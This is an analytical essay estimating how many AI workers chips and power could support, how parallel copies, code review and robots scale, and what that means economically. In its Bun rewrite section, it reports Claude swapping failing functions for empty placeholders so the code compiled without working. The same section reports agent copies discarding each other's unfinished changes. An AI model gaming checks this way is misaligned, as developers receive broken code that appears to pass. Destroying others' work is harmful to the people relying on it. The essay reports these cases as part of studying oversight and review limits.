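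The lower estimates have problems too. The threefold figure leaves out the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2023. Statistical studies of this kind may also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's review mentions a criticism that this could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower than a paper by the review's author estimated.

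*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that seem to agree on a three- to fourfold gain, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another measures the price of running models instead of the cost of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate based on the price of running models as 3.22-fold.

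All these numbers are also harder to interpret because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI's review describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of inventions may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if all progress came from this effect, capabilities would eventually stagnate once developers stopped adding computing power. However, the experiment used very small models, and its conclusions about large ones depend on extending the trend 100,000-fold.

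Epoch AI's reviewer estimates about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and admits that his estimate might change from day to day. For abilities that no model has yet, three- to tenfold a year seems a reasonable guess.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year. While that growth continues, the disagreement over how fast efficiency improves matters less. Suppose a model that could do most office work needed 1,000 times more effective training than today's, though nobody knows whether that number is close to right. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the model would arrive after 2.6 years with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, or after 1.8 years with a tenfold gain. If compute stopped growing, it would take 6.3 years or 3 years, respectively.

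### What three kinds of work would require

Cheaper training alone wouldn't solve the remaining problems, which differ from job to job. The figures below show roughly how large these problems are under illustrative assumptions.

**General office work** has plenty of training data, and the cost of training is small once it is spread over millions of copies. But a copy lacks experience of the firm. If a recruit needs three months, or 60 working days, to learn the job, the equivalent experience is about 14 million tokens at Epoch AI's rate, 14 times what a million-token context window holds. Good notes may well close much of this gap.

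Suppose that a model needs 3,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a specialised job, and that the records cover the full training of only 100 specialists. Sample efficiency would then have to improve 30-fold, which would take two to seven years at the benchmark rates above. With records from ten specialists, it would have to improve 300-fold.

A robot doing manual work in new surroundings must be very reliable. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 50-step job without a mistake only 8% of the time. To complete 95% of such jobs without a mistake, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time, or fail about one-fiftieth as often. That would take five or six improvements as large as the one Physical Intelligence got from practice. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes could finish as many jobs with a lower success rate per step.

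| Work | What is missing | Improvement required |
|---|---|---|
| General office work | Lasting memory of the firm | About 14 times more usable experience, with no cut in training compute |
| Specialised job with little data | Enough examples to learn from | About 30 times better sample efficiency, or 300 times with a tenth of the records |
| Manual work in new surroundings | Reliability over many steps | About 50 times fewer failures per step, or less if the robot can correct itself |

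## How many copies the hardware and electricity can support

Once a model is trained, chips and electricity limit how many copies can run at once. Researchers disagree widely about how many workers each chip is equivalent to. For the same OpenAI hardware, their estimates range from one worker for every five chips to more than a hundred workers per chip.

### Counting by tokens

Epoch AI calculated the figure of 7 million digital workers in October 2025, starting from the amount of text OpenAI's models generate. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, out of roughly 1.1 million in all. Chips rarely reach their rated speed when running language models, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it, which gives around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

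Usage figures give a similar total. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens, and use through other companies' software added another 25%, OpenAI's models were generating 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

It's harder to decide how many tokens make up a day's work. Epoch AI uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which makes OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. Counting only the words people write would greatly overstate the number of workers. Someone who writes 2,000 words a day produces about 2,700 tokens, and by that standard OpenAI's output would equal that of 7 billion writers.

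But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long people take to do them. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both conversions produced the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

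The METR conversion is the more convincing of the two because it measures finished work. But it covers only software, and the number of tokens equivalent to a given amount of human work varies from task to task. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator's thinking would amount to.

### Counting by brains

The alternative is to divide OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 9 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^25 FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the actual ratio is about 70.

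Some of that gap comes from working hours. The brain calculation is based on brains that run 24 hours a day, while a digital worker does eight hours of work a day. The same hardware matches about 350,000 workers on eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how much computation each token of thought takes. A person who thinks 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 10^14 operations per token. GPT-5 uses 200 to 1,200 times fewer. The brain estimate may be too high, much of the brain's activity may go into seeing and moving, or GPT-5's tokens may contain less thought than a person's.

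The METR results suggest that using lower-quality tokens that take less computation only partly explains why GPT-5 needs less computation than the brain estimate implies. Even at 8 million tokens for a day's work and 600 billion FLOP for each token, GPT-5 needs about 5 × 10^18 operations, one-sixth of the brain estimate for eight hours. At the lower ends of both ranges, it needs several hundred times less than a brain. However, these tasks suit GPT-5, and there are many jobs it can't do with any amount of computation.

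### How many workers per chip

Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 chips gives about 15 workers per chip. The brain calculation gives 0.2, or 0.7 if the chip runs for three eight-hour shifts a day. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 0.8 to about 600 workers per chip.

The estimate of fifteen workers per chip is consistent with the estimate that one copy of a leading model needs a few dozen chips. It takes that many chips to hold the model's parameters in memory, but they can use the same parameters for many tasks at once. A group of 40 chips would then do the work of 600 people. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman similarly says that a thousand chips could together hold a larger model, the size of a brain, and would then run it thousands of times as often as a brain runs.

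The number of digital workers per chip can also be estimated from prices. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculates that an hour of expert work costs about $6 at the prices developers charge for their models, roughly half the hourly price of an H100 from Amazon. Half an hour of chip time therefore replaces an hour of human time, so one chip can do the work of two people at any moment, or six digital workers over a full day. This is within the range of 5 to 50 per chip implied by the METR results.

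But Amazon's price is high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour in 2024 for the equivalent of an H100. At that price, $6 buys three hours, and the chip replaces only one digital worker. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the $6 also includes the developer's profit.

Text that a model reads also takes computation. Milkweed cites tests on machine-learning research in which AI agents, given eight hours, read about 29 million tokens and wrote 500,000. Developers can save and reuse much of the computation for text that a model reads repeatedly, but counting only the tokens it writes still leaves out some of the computation required.

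### The chips that exist

OpenAI's stock of chips has grown since the October estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the stock at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run models for users.

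Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then and that perhaps 16 million of them were running. The table shows how many digital workers these stocks could support.

| Hardware at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | 0.2 workers per chip | 1 worker per chip | 15 workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
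| Half of OpenAI's chips | 0.87 million | 0.2 million | 0.9 million | 13 million |
| All chips at the five labs | 6.1 million | 1.2 million | 6.1 million | 92 million |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 million | 3.2 million | 16 million | 240 million |

Milkweed puts the world's knowledge workers at about a billion. Even if each AI chip could do the work of 15 people, all the world's AI chips would match only a quarter of those workers, with no capacity left for training, research or recommending videos. If each chip could do the work of one person, they would match less than 2%. So even if a model could do every office job and was easy to copy, a shortage of chips would at first have limited how many copies could run.

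The shortage of chips may not last long. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, adding about 13 million H100 equivalents. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, as they have since 2024, cumulative sales will pass a billion H100 equivalents in early 2030, enough for a billion AI workers if each chip runs one. If each chip runs 15, about 70 million chips would be enough, and cumulative sales would reach that number in 2027.

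Growth in sales depends heavily on spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, in spurts as new generations of chips arrive. Spending therefore has to grow about 68% a year for sales to grow 2.5-fold a year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and at that growth rate would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. Investors are unlikely to spend that much unless AI is already earning a great deal. If spending stopped growing after 2026 and only the chips improved, total sales would pass a billion in late 2032. Neither date accounts for chips wearing out.

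The leading labs have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by renting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI points out that if two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's computing power keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total only triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can add copies only as fast as the industry makes chips.

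### Electricity for a billion workers

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Across 1.74 million H100 equivalents, that is about 1.1 kilowatts each, including the servers and networking around the chip. Epoch AI thinks this figure most likely refers to the peak demand of the computing equipment, so cooling and other overheads could add 10% to 70%.

A billion digital workers with one chip each would need about 1.1 terawatts. That is 20 times the average power used by all data centres in 2025 (55 gigawatts, or about 485 terawatt-hours over the year) and about 6% of all the energy people now use. The total would fall to 75 gigawatts if each chip could run 15 workers, and rise to 5.5 terawatts, nearly a third of human energy use, if each worker needed five chips.

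Electricity would cost little compared with the wages that AI copies could replace. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1.1-kilowatt chip uses 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour. If it replaced one worker who earned $100 an hour, its owner could pay a hundred times today's electricity price and still save most of the wage. Even if it took five chips to replace the worker, their electricity would cost only 55 cents an hour. The difficulty is generating and delivering enough power for many copies, since power stations and grid connections take years to build.

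### What the brain's 20 watts prove

The human brain runs on 20 watts, which would cost a fraction of a cent an hour at household electricity prices. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman asks what would happen if computers could do the work of top professionals on the same power. Computers doing the work of a billion such professionals would need 20 gigawatts, or about 7 if each machine covered three shifts.

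Shulman extends this to the whole planet. Capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 brain-like computers each. At $100 an hour, day and night, the computers' work would be worth about $50 billion a year per person. The number of computers follows from his assumptions, but the $50 billion is based on wages that exist only because skilled labour is scarce, and the supply of labour here would be enormous, so the figure should not be read as income.

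The brain is proof that physics allows a 20-watt object to do human work, but not that a factory can make one out of silicon, and it doesn't indicate when anybody will know how. Evolution refined nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers cannot yet copy the result.

The efficiency gap between chips and the brain depends on how much computation the brain does, as well as on its 20 watts of power. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 5 × 10^13 operations a second for each watt. OpenAI's hardware does about 1.8 × 10^12 at its rated speed, so the brain is about 28 times as efficient. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chips are already more than three times as efficient as the brain, while at the top the brain is nearly 3,000 times as efficient as the chips.

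Comparing the power needed for the same work is more useful. At 15 workers per chip, each digital worker uses about 75 watts, almost four times as much as a brain but less than the 100 watts a whole human body uses. At one worker per chip, each uses 55 times as much as a brain.

Shulman's broader conclusion would hold even if chips were much less efficient than brains. A million watts per person would run about 900 chips at today's 1.1 kilowatts each. Even if each chip did only one person's work, everyone on Earth could have 900 digital workers before sunlight became the limit. An economy would have to grow enormously to approach that limit, and chips as efficient as brains would raise it.

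### Getting more work from each watt

Chips use less power for the same computation every year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. OpenAI's hardware has improved almost as quickly:

| End of year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents | Power per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
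| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.1 kW |

This is a gain of about 33% a year, though the early power figures are heavily rounded. Newer chips should continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 uses 1,453 watts, including its share of the server's power, while Nvidia's later GB200 uses 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, or about 830 watts per H100 equivalent. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, power use would fall from 1.1 kilowatts to 20 watts in about 12 years.

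Better software and faster memory can also get more work out of the same nominal computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as the year before. If chips also became 40% more energy-efficient, the work done per watt rose about 2.5-fold. One year is too short to establish a trend, but at that rate, getting from 1.1 kilowatts to 20 watts per worker would take between four and five years instead of 12.

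### Whether AI work is getting cheaper

The price of running language models has fallen much faster than better hardware alone would explain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Milkweed gives the example of GPT-4-level performance, which fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in less than two years.

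Milkweed extrapolates from this that if the cost of inference falls at least tenfold a year, the world's chips could match 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. That is too optimistic because the price declines, like the highest estimates of training efficiency, are for abilities that models already have. A company that wants to automate harder work will usually need the newest model. If worldwide capacity instead grows 4.6-fold a year, going from 1% to 100% takes three years rather than two.

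The cost of a completed task can rise even as the price per token falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model writes 20 times as many before it answers, each answer costs twice as much. Failed attempts also raise the cost. If a model succeeds half the time and failures cost as much as successes, each completed task costs on average twice as much as a single attempt, plus the cost of detecting the failures.

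The available figures don't show whether the price per task is still falling. In the machine-learning tests, agents cost about $15 for each hour they were given, compared with about $230 an hour for the human experts. Milkweed's figure for software tasks is $6 per hour of human work, and Epoch AI's for GPT-5 is $1 to $10. The lower figures could reflect a decline, but the tasks were different, and the $15 was spent whether or not the attempt succeeded. The price of a task that models can already do well has almost certainly fallen, because a buyer can switch to a smaller model. The price of the hardest tasks that models can do at any given time may stay level or rise.

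Shortages can also push prices up while the underlying costs fall. Epoch AI reports that renting AI chips became about 30% more expensive in 2026. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Companies evidently have uses for more copies than the hardware can run, which supports the expectation that AI labour will find buyers but suggests that it may not be cheap immediately.

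### The gains each count requires

The table shows what a billion digital workers would need at three rates. The last two columns assume that these workers must run on 55 gigawatts, the average power used by all data centres in 2025.

| Workers per chip | Chips needed | Increase over chips running at the end of 2025 | Power at 2025 efficiency | Efficiency gain to fit 55 GW | Time at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
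| 0.2 | 5 billion | 310-fold | 5.5 TW | 100-fold | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 billion | 63-fold | 1.1 TW | 20-fold | 9 years |
| 15 | 70 million | 4-fold | 75 GW | 1.4-fold | 1 year |

Capacity can grow beyond 55 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone expects a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and efficiency improves by 40% a year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100 equivalents, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025.

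The bottom row describes tasks that GPT-5 could already do. A model that could take over whole jobs might well be larger and generate more tokens. If it used five times as much computation per token and three times as many tokens for a day's work, each chip would support one worker instead of 15. A billion workers would then need about a billion chips and 1.1 terawatts of power, unless better hardware and software offset the increase.

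## Whether copies working day and night finish more work

An AI system can work through the night, and its owner can also run more copies of it. A machine that never stops works 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time worker, which is the most that longer hours can add. The number of copies can keep growing as long as someone supplies the hardware.

### Hours and copies

For software, estimates of digital workers based on chip counts already include night work. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI counts 24 hours of output a day, so multiplying it by three because AI doesn't sleep would count the night hours twice. Working at night adds output only if the chips would otherwise be idle, for instance because most customers are asleep.

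Working day and night finishes a single job sooner. A copy that works at a person's speed gets through a full-time worker's year of 2,000 hours in 83 days. Adding copies doesn't always speed up a job, because when each step depends on the one before, a second copy has nothing to do until the first has finished.

Factories are different because analysts usually count their capacity in machines. A metal press that runs for one eight-hour shift a day could produce up to three times as much if robots kept it running around the clock.

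### What one company got for 20 times as much AI

If output grew in proportion to copies, companies that use far more AI would produce far more. Software companies are the best place to check this because they record every change to their code. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, and developers worked only about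 one more day a month.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers' preferred estimate compares the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. The result is a 1.46-fold gain, but its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had plenty of new code, so He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% on code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% on older ones, which could be chance.

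Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it leaves out what the company spent on an older tool that Claude Code replaced, but the difference would clearly still be large if that spending were included.

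The spending may still have been worthwhile. If AI caused the whole increase over those months, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens, which would buy very little of an engineer's time.

### From code to products

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

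| What the study counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The paper attributes this gap to the human work that follows coding. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between coding and this later work, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, and if the two kinds of work are equally important, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by 26% with no extra time spent on the later work. If people moved all their coding time to the later work, doubling the time spent on it, output could rise to 2.5 times its original level.

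Counting releases may understate the progress, since a release can contain one new feature or ten. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, although developers were publishing more new apps overall. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI might be more helpful.

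### Why 1,000 copies don't finish 1,000 times sooner

Computer scientists have a simple formula for the gain from dividing a job, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies share the rest,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Copies | 1% in sequence | 10% in sequence | 30% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9× | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| 64 | 39× | 8.8× | 3.2× |
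| 1,000 | 91× | 9.9× | 3.3× |
| Unlimited | 100× | 10× | 3.3× |

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, going from 64 copies to 1,000 hardly speeds it up. Working through the night still speeds it up, as long as AI performs the sequential steps too. If a person has to do them, those steps don't get done until morning.

The formula applies to a single job. A company with 1,000 unrelated jobs can give one to each copy, and total output rises in proportion to the number of copies. This is why copying looks much more powerful for answering customers' letters than for designing an aircraft. But once there are enough copies to answer all the letters, additional copies need different work.

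Copies can also waste effort by doing the same work. Suppose a program fails for an unknown reason, there are 100 possible causes, and 64 copies each pick one at random to investigate. On average, they will look at only 47 different causes. Copies of the same model probably favour the same guesses, which makes the overlap worse. Someone can prevent this by giving each copy a different cause from a list, but for many problems writing the list is the hard part.

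### A job that 64 copies could share

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, and in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product. However, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program, which supports the claim that the new version is in everyday use.

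Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For the full job, he set up about 50 workflows in which copies of Claude repeated a fixed series of steps. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Typically, one copy wrote a change, two checked it for faults and a fourth corrected it, so only about a quarter of the copies were writing new code.

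This job was unusually easy to divide. The old program already defined what the new one should do, which left few decisions to make, and copies could translate most files separately. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that didn't depend on the program's language, so a copy could find out whether its change worked without asking Sumner. When about 16,000 errors stopped the Rust code from compiling, the workflow sorted them by file and divided them among the copies.

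Even so, the copies interfered with each other's work. Two minutes after Sumner started them on the full set of files, they were setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished changes, and he had to forbid the commands that did this. A slow search by a single copy could freeze the shared disk for minutes. For most of the 11 days, he read the output, looked for problems and had Claude change the workflows.

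To estimate roughly what each gain contributed, suppose the small team had been three engineers working 2,000 hours each, or 6,000 hours in all. A year is 33 times as long as the 11 days. Working day and night accounts for a factor of 4.4, which leaves a factor of 7.6 for the number of copies and their speed. There were 64 copies, 21 times the number of engineers, so if all of them had run the whole time, each hour of a copy's work would have replaced about 21 minutes of an engineer's. The copies did not always all run, so the true figure is probably higher.

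### Mistakes that copies have in common

When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled but didn't work. One person might have taken the same shortcut, but 64 people would be unlikely to all misread the instruction the same way. However, correcting the mistake was faster than retraining 64 people would have been. Sumner added one rule telling the reviewing copies to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem was gone a few hours later.

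Shared mistakes matter most when copies check each other, as Catalini and colleagues warn. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only 4%. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the faults each one misses are faults that no copy would ever notice, two copies would both miss about 11%, and even a thousand copies would all miss 10%.

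The person in charge can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer different information or using a different model. In the Bun project, the reviewing copies saw the change without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. They caught serious errors this way, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. Tests are an even better safeguard, because they don't have the model's blind spots unless the model also wrote them.

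### AI research

Research offers an agent less to test its work against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent worked on one question and had six days and $3,000 to spend on running models. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

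The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Lack of time doesn't explain the low scores. Six days around the clock is 144 hours, equal to 18 working days, yet the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half their budget. In this case AI was better at recognising poor work than at improving it. The agents asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

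Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models. The results suggest that running such an agent longer, or running more copies of it, would have produced more experiments without answering the question.

AI companies use their own models heavily for research, but outsiders cannot check the figures they publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a person worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Many of the agent hours probably come from agents working side by side, since OpenAI also finds that more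 researchers are running four or more agents at once. The investor Tunguz (2026) interprets the 3.1 figure as AI working a second and third shift, which is possible because one agent running day and night for each researcher would produce a similar number.

Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This limits what agents can do overnight. If an agent starts at six in the evening and gets stuck at ten, it makes no progress until someone arrives at nine the next morning, so it has worked for only four of the 15 hours. Its chips can switch to another task, but the original one is still delayed. OpenAI says overall research progress probably won't keep up with its figures on agent use.

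Anthropic reports using even more agents, with about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. In a week, that many agents would run for as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without people in any area the company measured. None of these figures shows how much faster research is going, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

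### Whether better models need less checking

One reply is that people check AI closely only while it is unreliable, so the shortage of reviewers will disappear as models improve. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, on both short and long tasks. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

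The company that wanted to double its pull requests provides a better test, because it did reduce human checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If people had been catching many serious faults, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

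But people may have checked less because they couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests with any comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reversals also reveal only faults that someone notices fairly soon, not code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size, which doesn't suggest that they were easier to check.

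Data from other organisations point the same way and are just as hard to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period, people there reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, but the share they reviewed from developers who run fleets of agents fell below 30%. That share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before those developers had such agents, so they may always have worked on projects with looser rules.

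Software can also decide which work a person needs to see. Anthropic's automatic monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of these go to people. This evidently lets a few reviewers watch over many agents. However, the monitor is there for safety, which is a different task from judging whether a research result is worth pursuing.

Better models will very probably need less checking where good tests exist, as they did for Bun. In research and design, the evidence so far shows that people are checking less, but they may still need to check as much as before. A company could test this by letting a random sample of changes skip human review, then comparing their faults with those of reviewed changes a year later.

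### Robots on the night shift

A robot that never stopped could match one full-time worker at 23% of a person's speed. A more realistic robot might run for 20 hours a day on 350 days a year, or 7,000 hours. At human speed it would do the work of 3.5 full-time workers, at half speed 1.75, and at quarter speed slightly less than one. A slow robot can therefore still be useful, and how soon it pays for itself depends as much on its hours as on its speed.

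Breakdowns matter more at night, when there may be nobody to fix them. Suppose a robot stops once every eight hours on average, because it has dropped a part or a joint has overheated, and a technician needs half an hour to restart it. With a technician always at hand, it runs 94% of the time. If the building is empty for 16 hours and a stopped robot has to wait until morning, it will run for only about seven of those hours on average. The factory therefore needs some people at night, though one technician could look after up to 17 such robots, or fewer when several stop at once.

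Production lines make this harder. If a line has 20 robots that each run 98% of the time, and any stoppage halts the whole line, it runs only 67% of the time. Factories can keep a stock of half-finished parts between stations so that a short stoppage at one doesn't halt the others, but this costs money and takes up space. The line also can't run faster than its slowest robot.

Much industrial equipment already runs at night. Power stations and oil refineries operate around the clock, and any factory can hire a night shift if the extra output is worth the wages. This may be why running plants day and night cuts the doubling time in Binder's calculation only from 15 months to 11, much less than the extra hours would suggest.

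Machines that run more hours a day wear out sooner. One that is good for 20,000 hours of use lasts ten years on a single shift but only 2.3 years if it never stops. It does the same total work either way, but running it nonstop finishes that work almost eight years sooner, and its owner can use the earlier output to build more machines.

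## How long robots and factories take to build and pay for themselves

The investment horizon for copying a machine is the time it takes to build the copy plus the time the copy takes to earn back its price. A person needs about 20 years of raising and training before they start earning. A robot might pay for itself within weeks of leaving the factory, but the factory has to be built first, along with the chip plants and power stations that robots depend on.

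### When a robot has earned its price

Payback time is how long a machine must work to earn what it cost. For a robot that replaces paid labour,

payback time in weeks = price / (hourly wage × speed × hours a week − weekly running costs)

where speed is 1 for a robot that works as fast as a person.

Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works all 168 hours of the week in place of labour costing $30 an hour. Leaving out running costs, it earns $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. Forethought starts from an American manual worker's annual earnings of about $40,000. It triples that figure because the robot works three shifts, then doubles the result on the assumption that AI would make the robot as productive as the best workers. That comes to $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

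The two robots would earn similar amounts, with Binder's making $262,000 a year, so almost all of the difference in payback time comes from the price. Forethought estimates that a humanoid currently costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, which gives payback times of 6.5 weeks to 7.5 months. Binder's $30,000 is a forecast of the price if manufacturers make robots in the same numbers as cars.

Binder writes that his robot replaces "a single human worker", but at 168 hours a week it would have to do the jobs of about four. If it had only one 40-hour job, it would take 25 weeks to pay for itself. Slower robots would take longer. The table keeps the wage at $30 and leaves out running costs.

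| Speed compared with a person | Hours a week | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 168 | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Same | 100 | 10 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Half | 168 | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Half | 100 | 20 weeks | 67 weeks |
| Half | 40 | 50 weeks | 167 weeks |

Running costs delay payback most for slow robots. If repairs, electricity and supervision cost $500 a week, Binder's robot takes 6.6 weeks to pay for itself instead of six. With the same running costs, it takes 30 weeks instead of 20 if it works at half speed for 100 hours a week.

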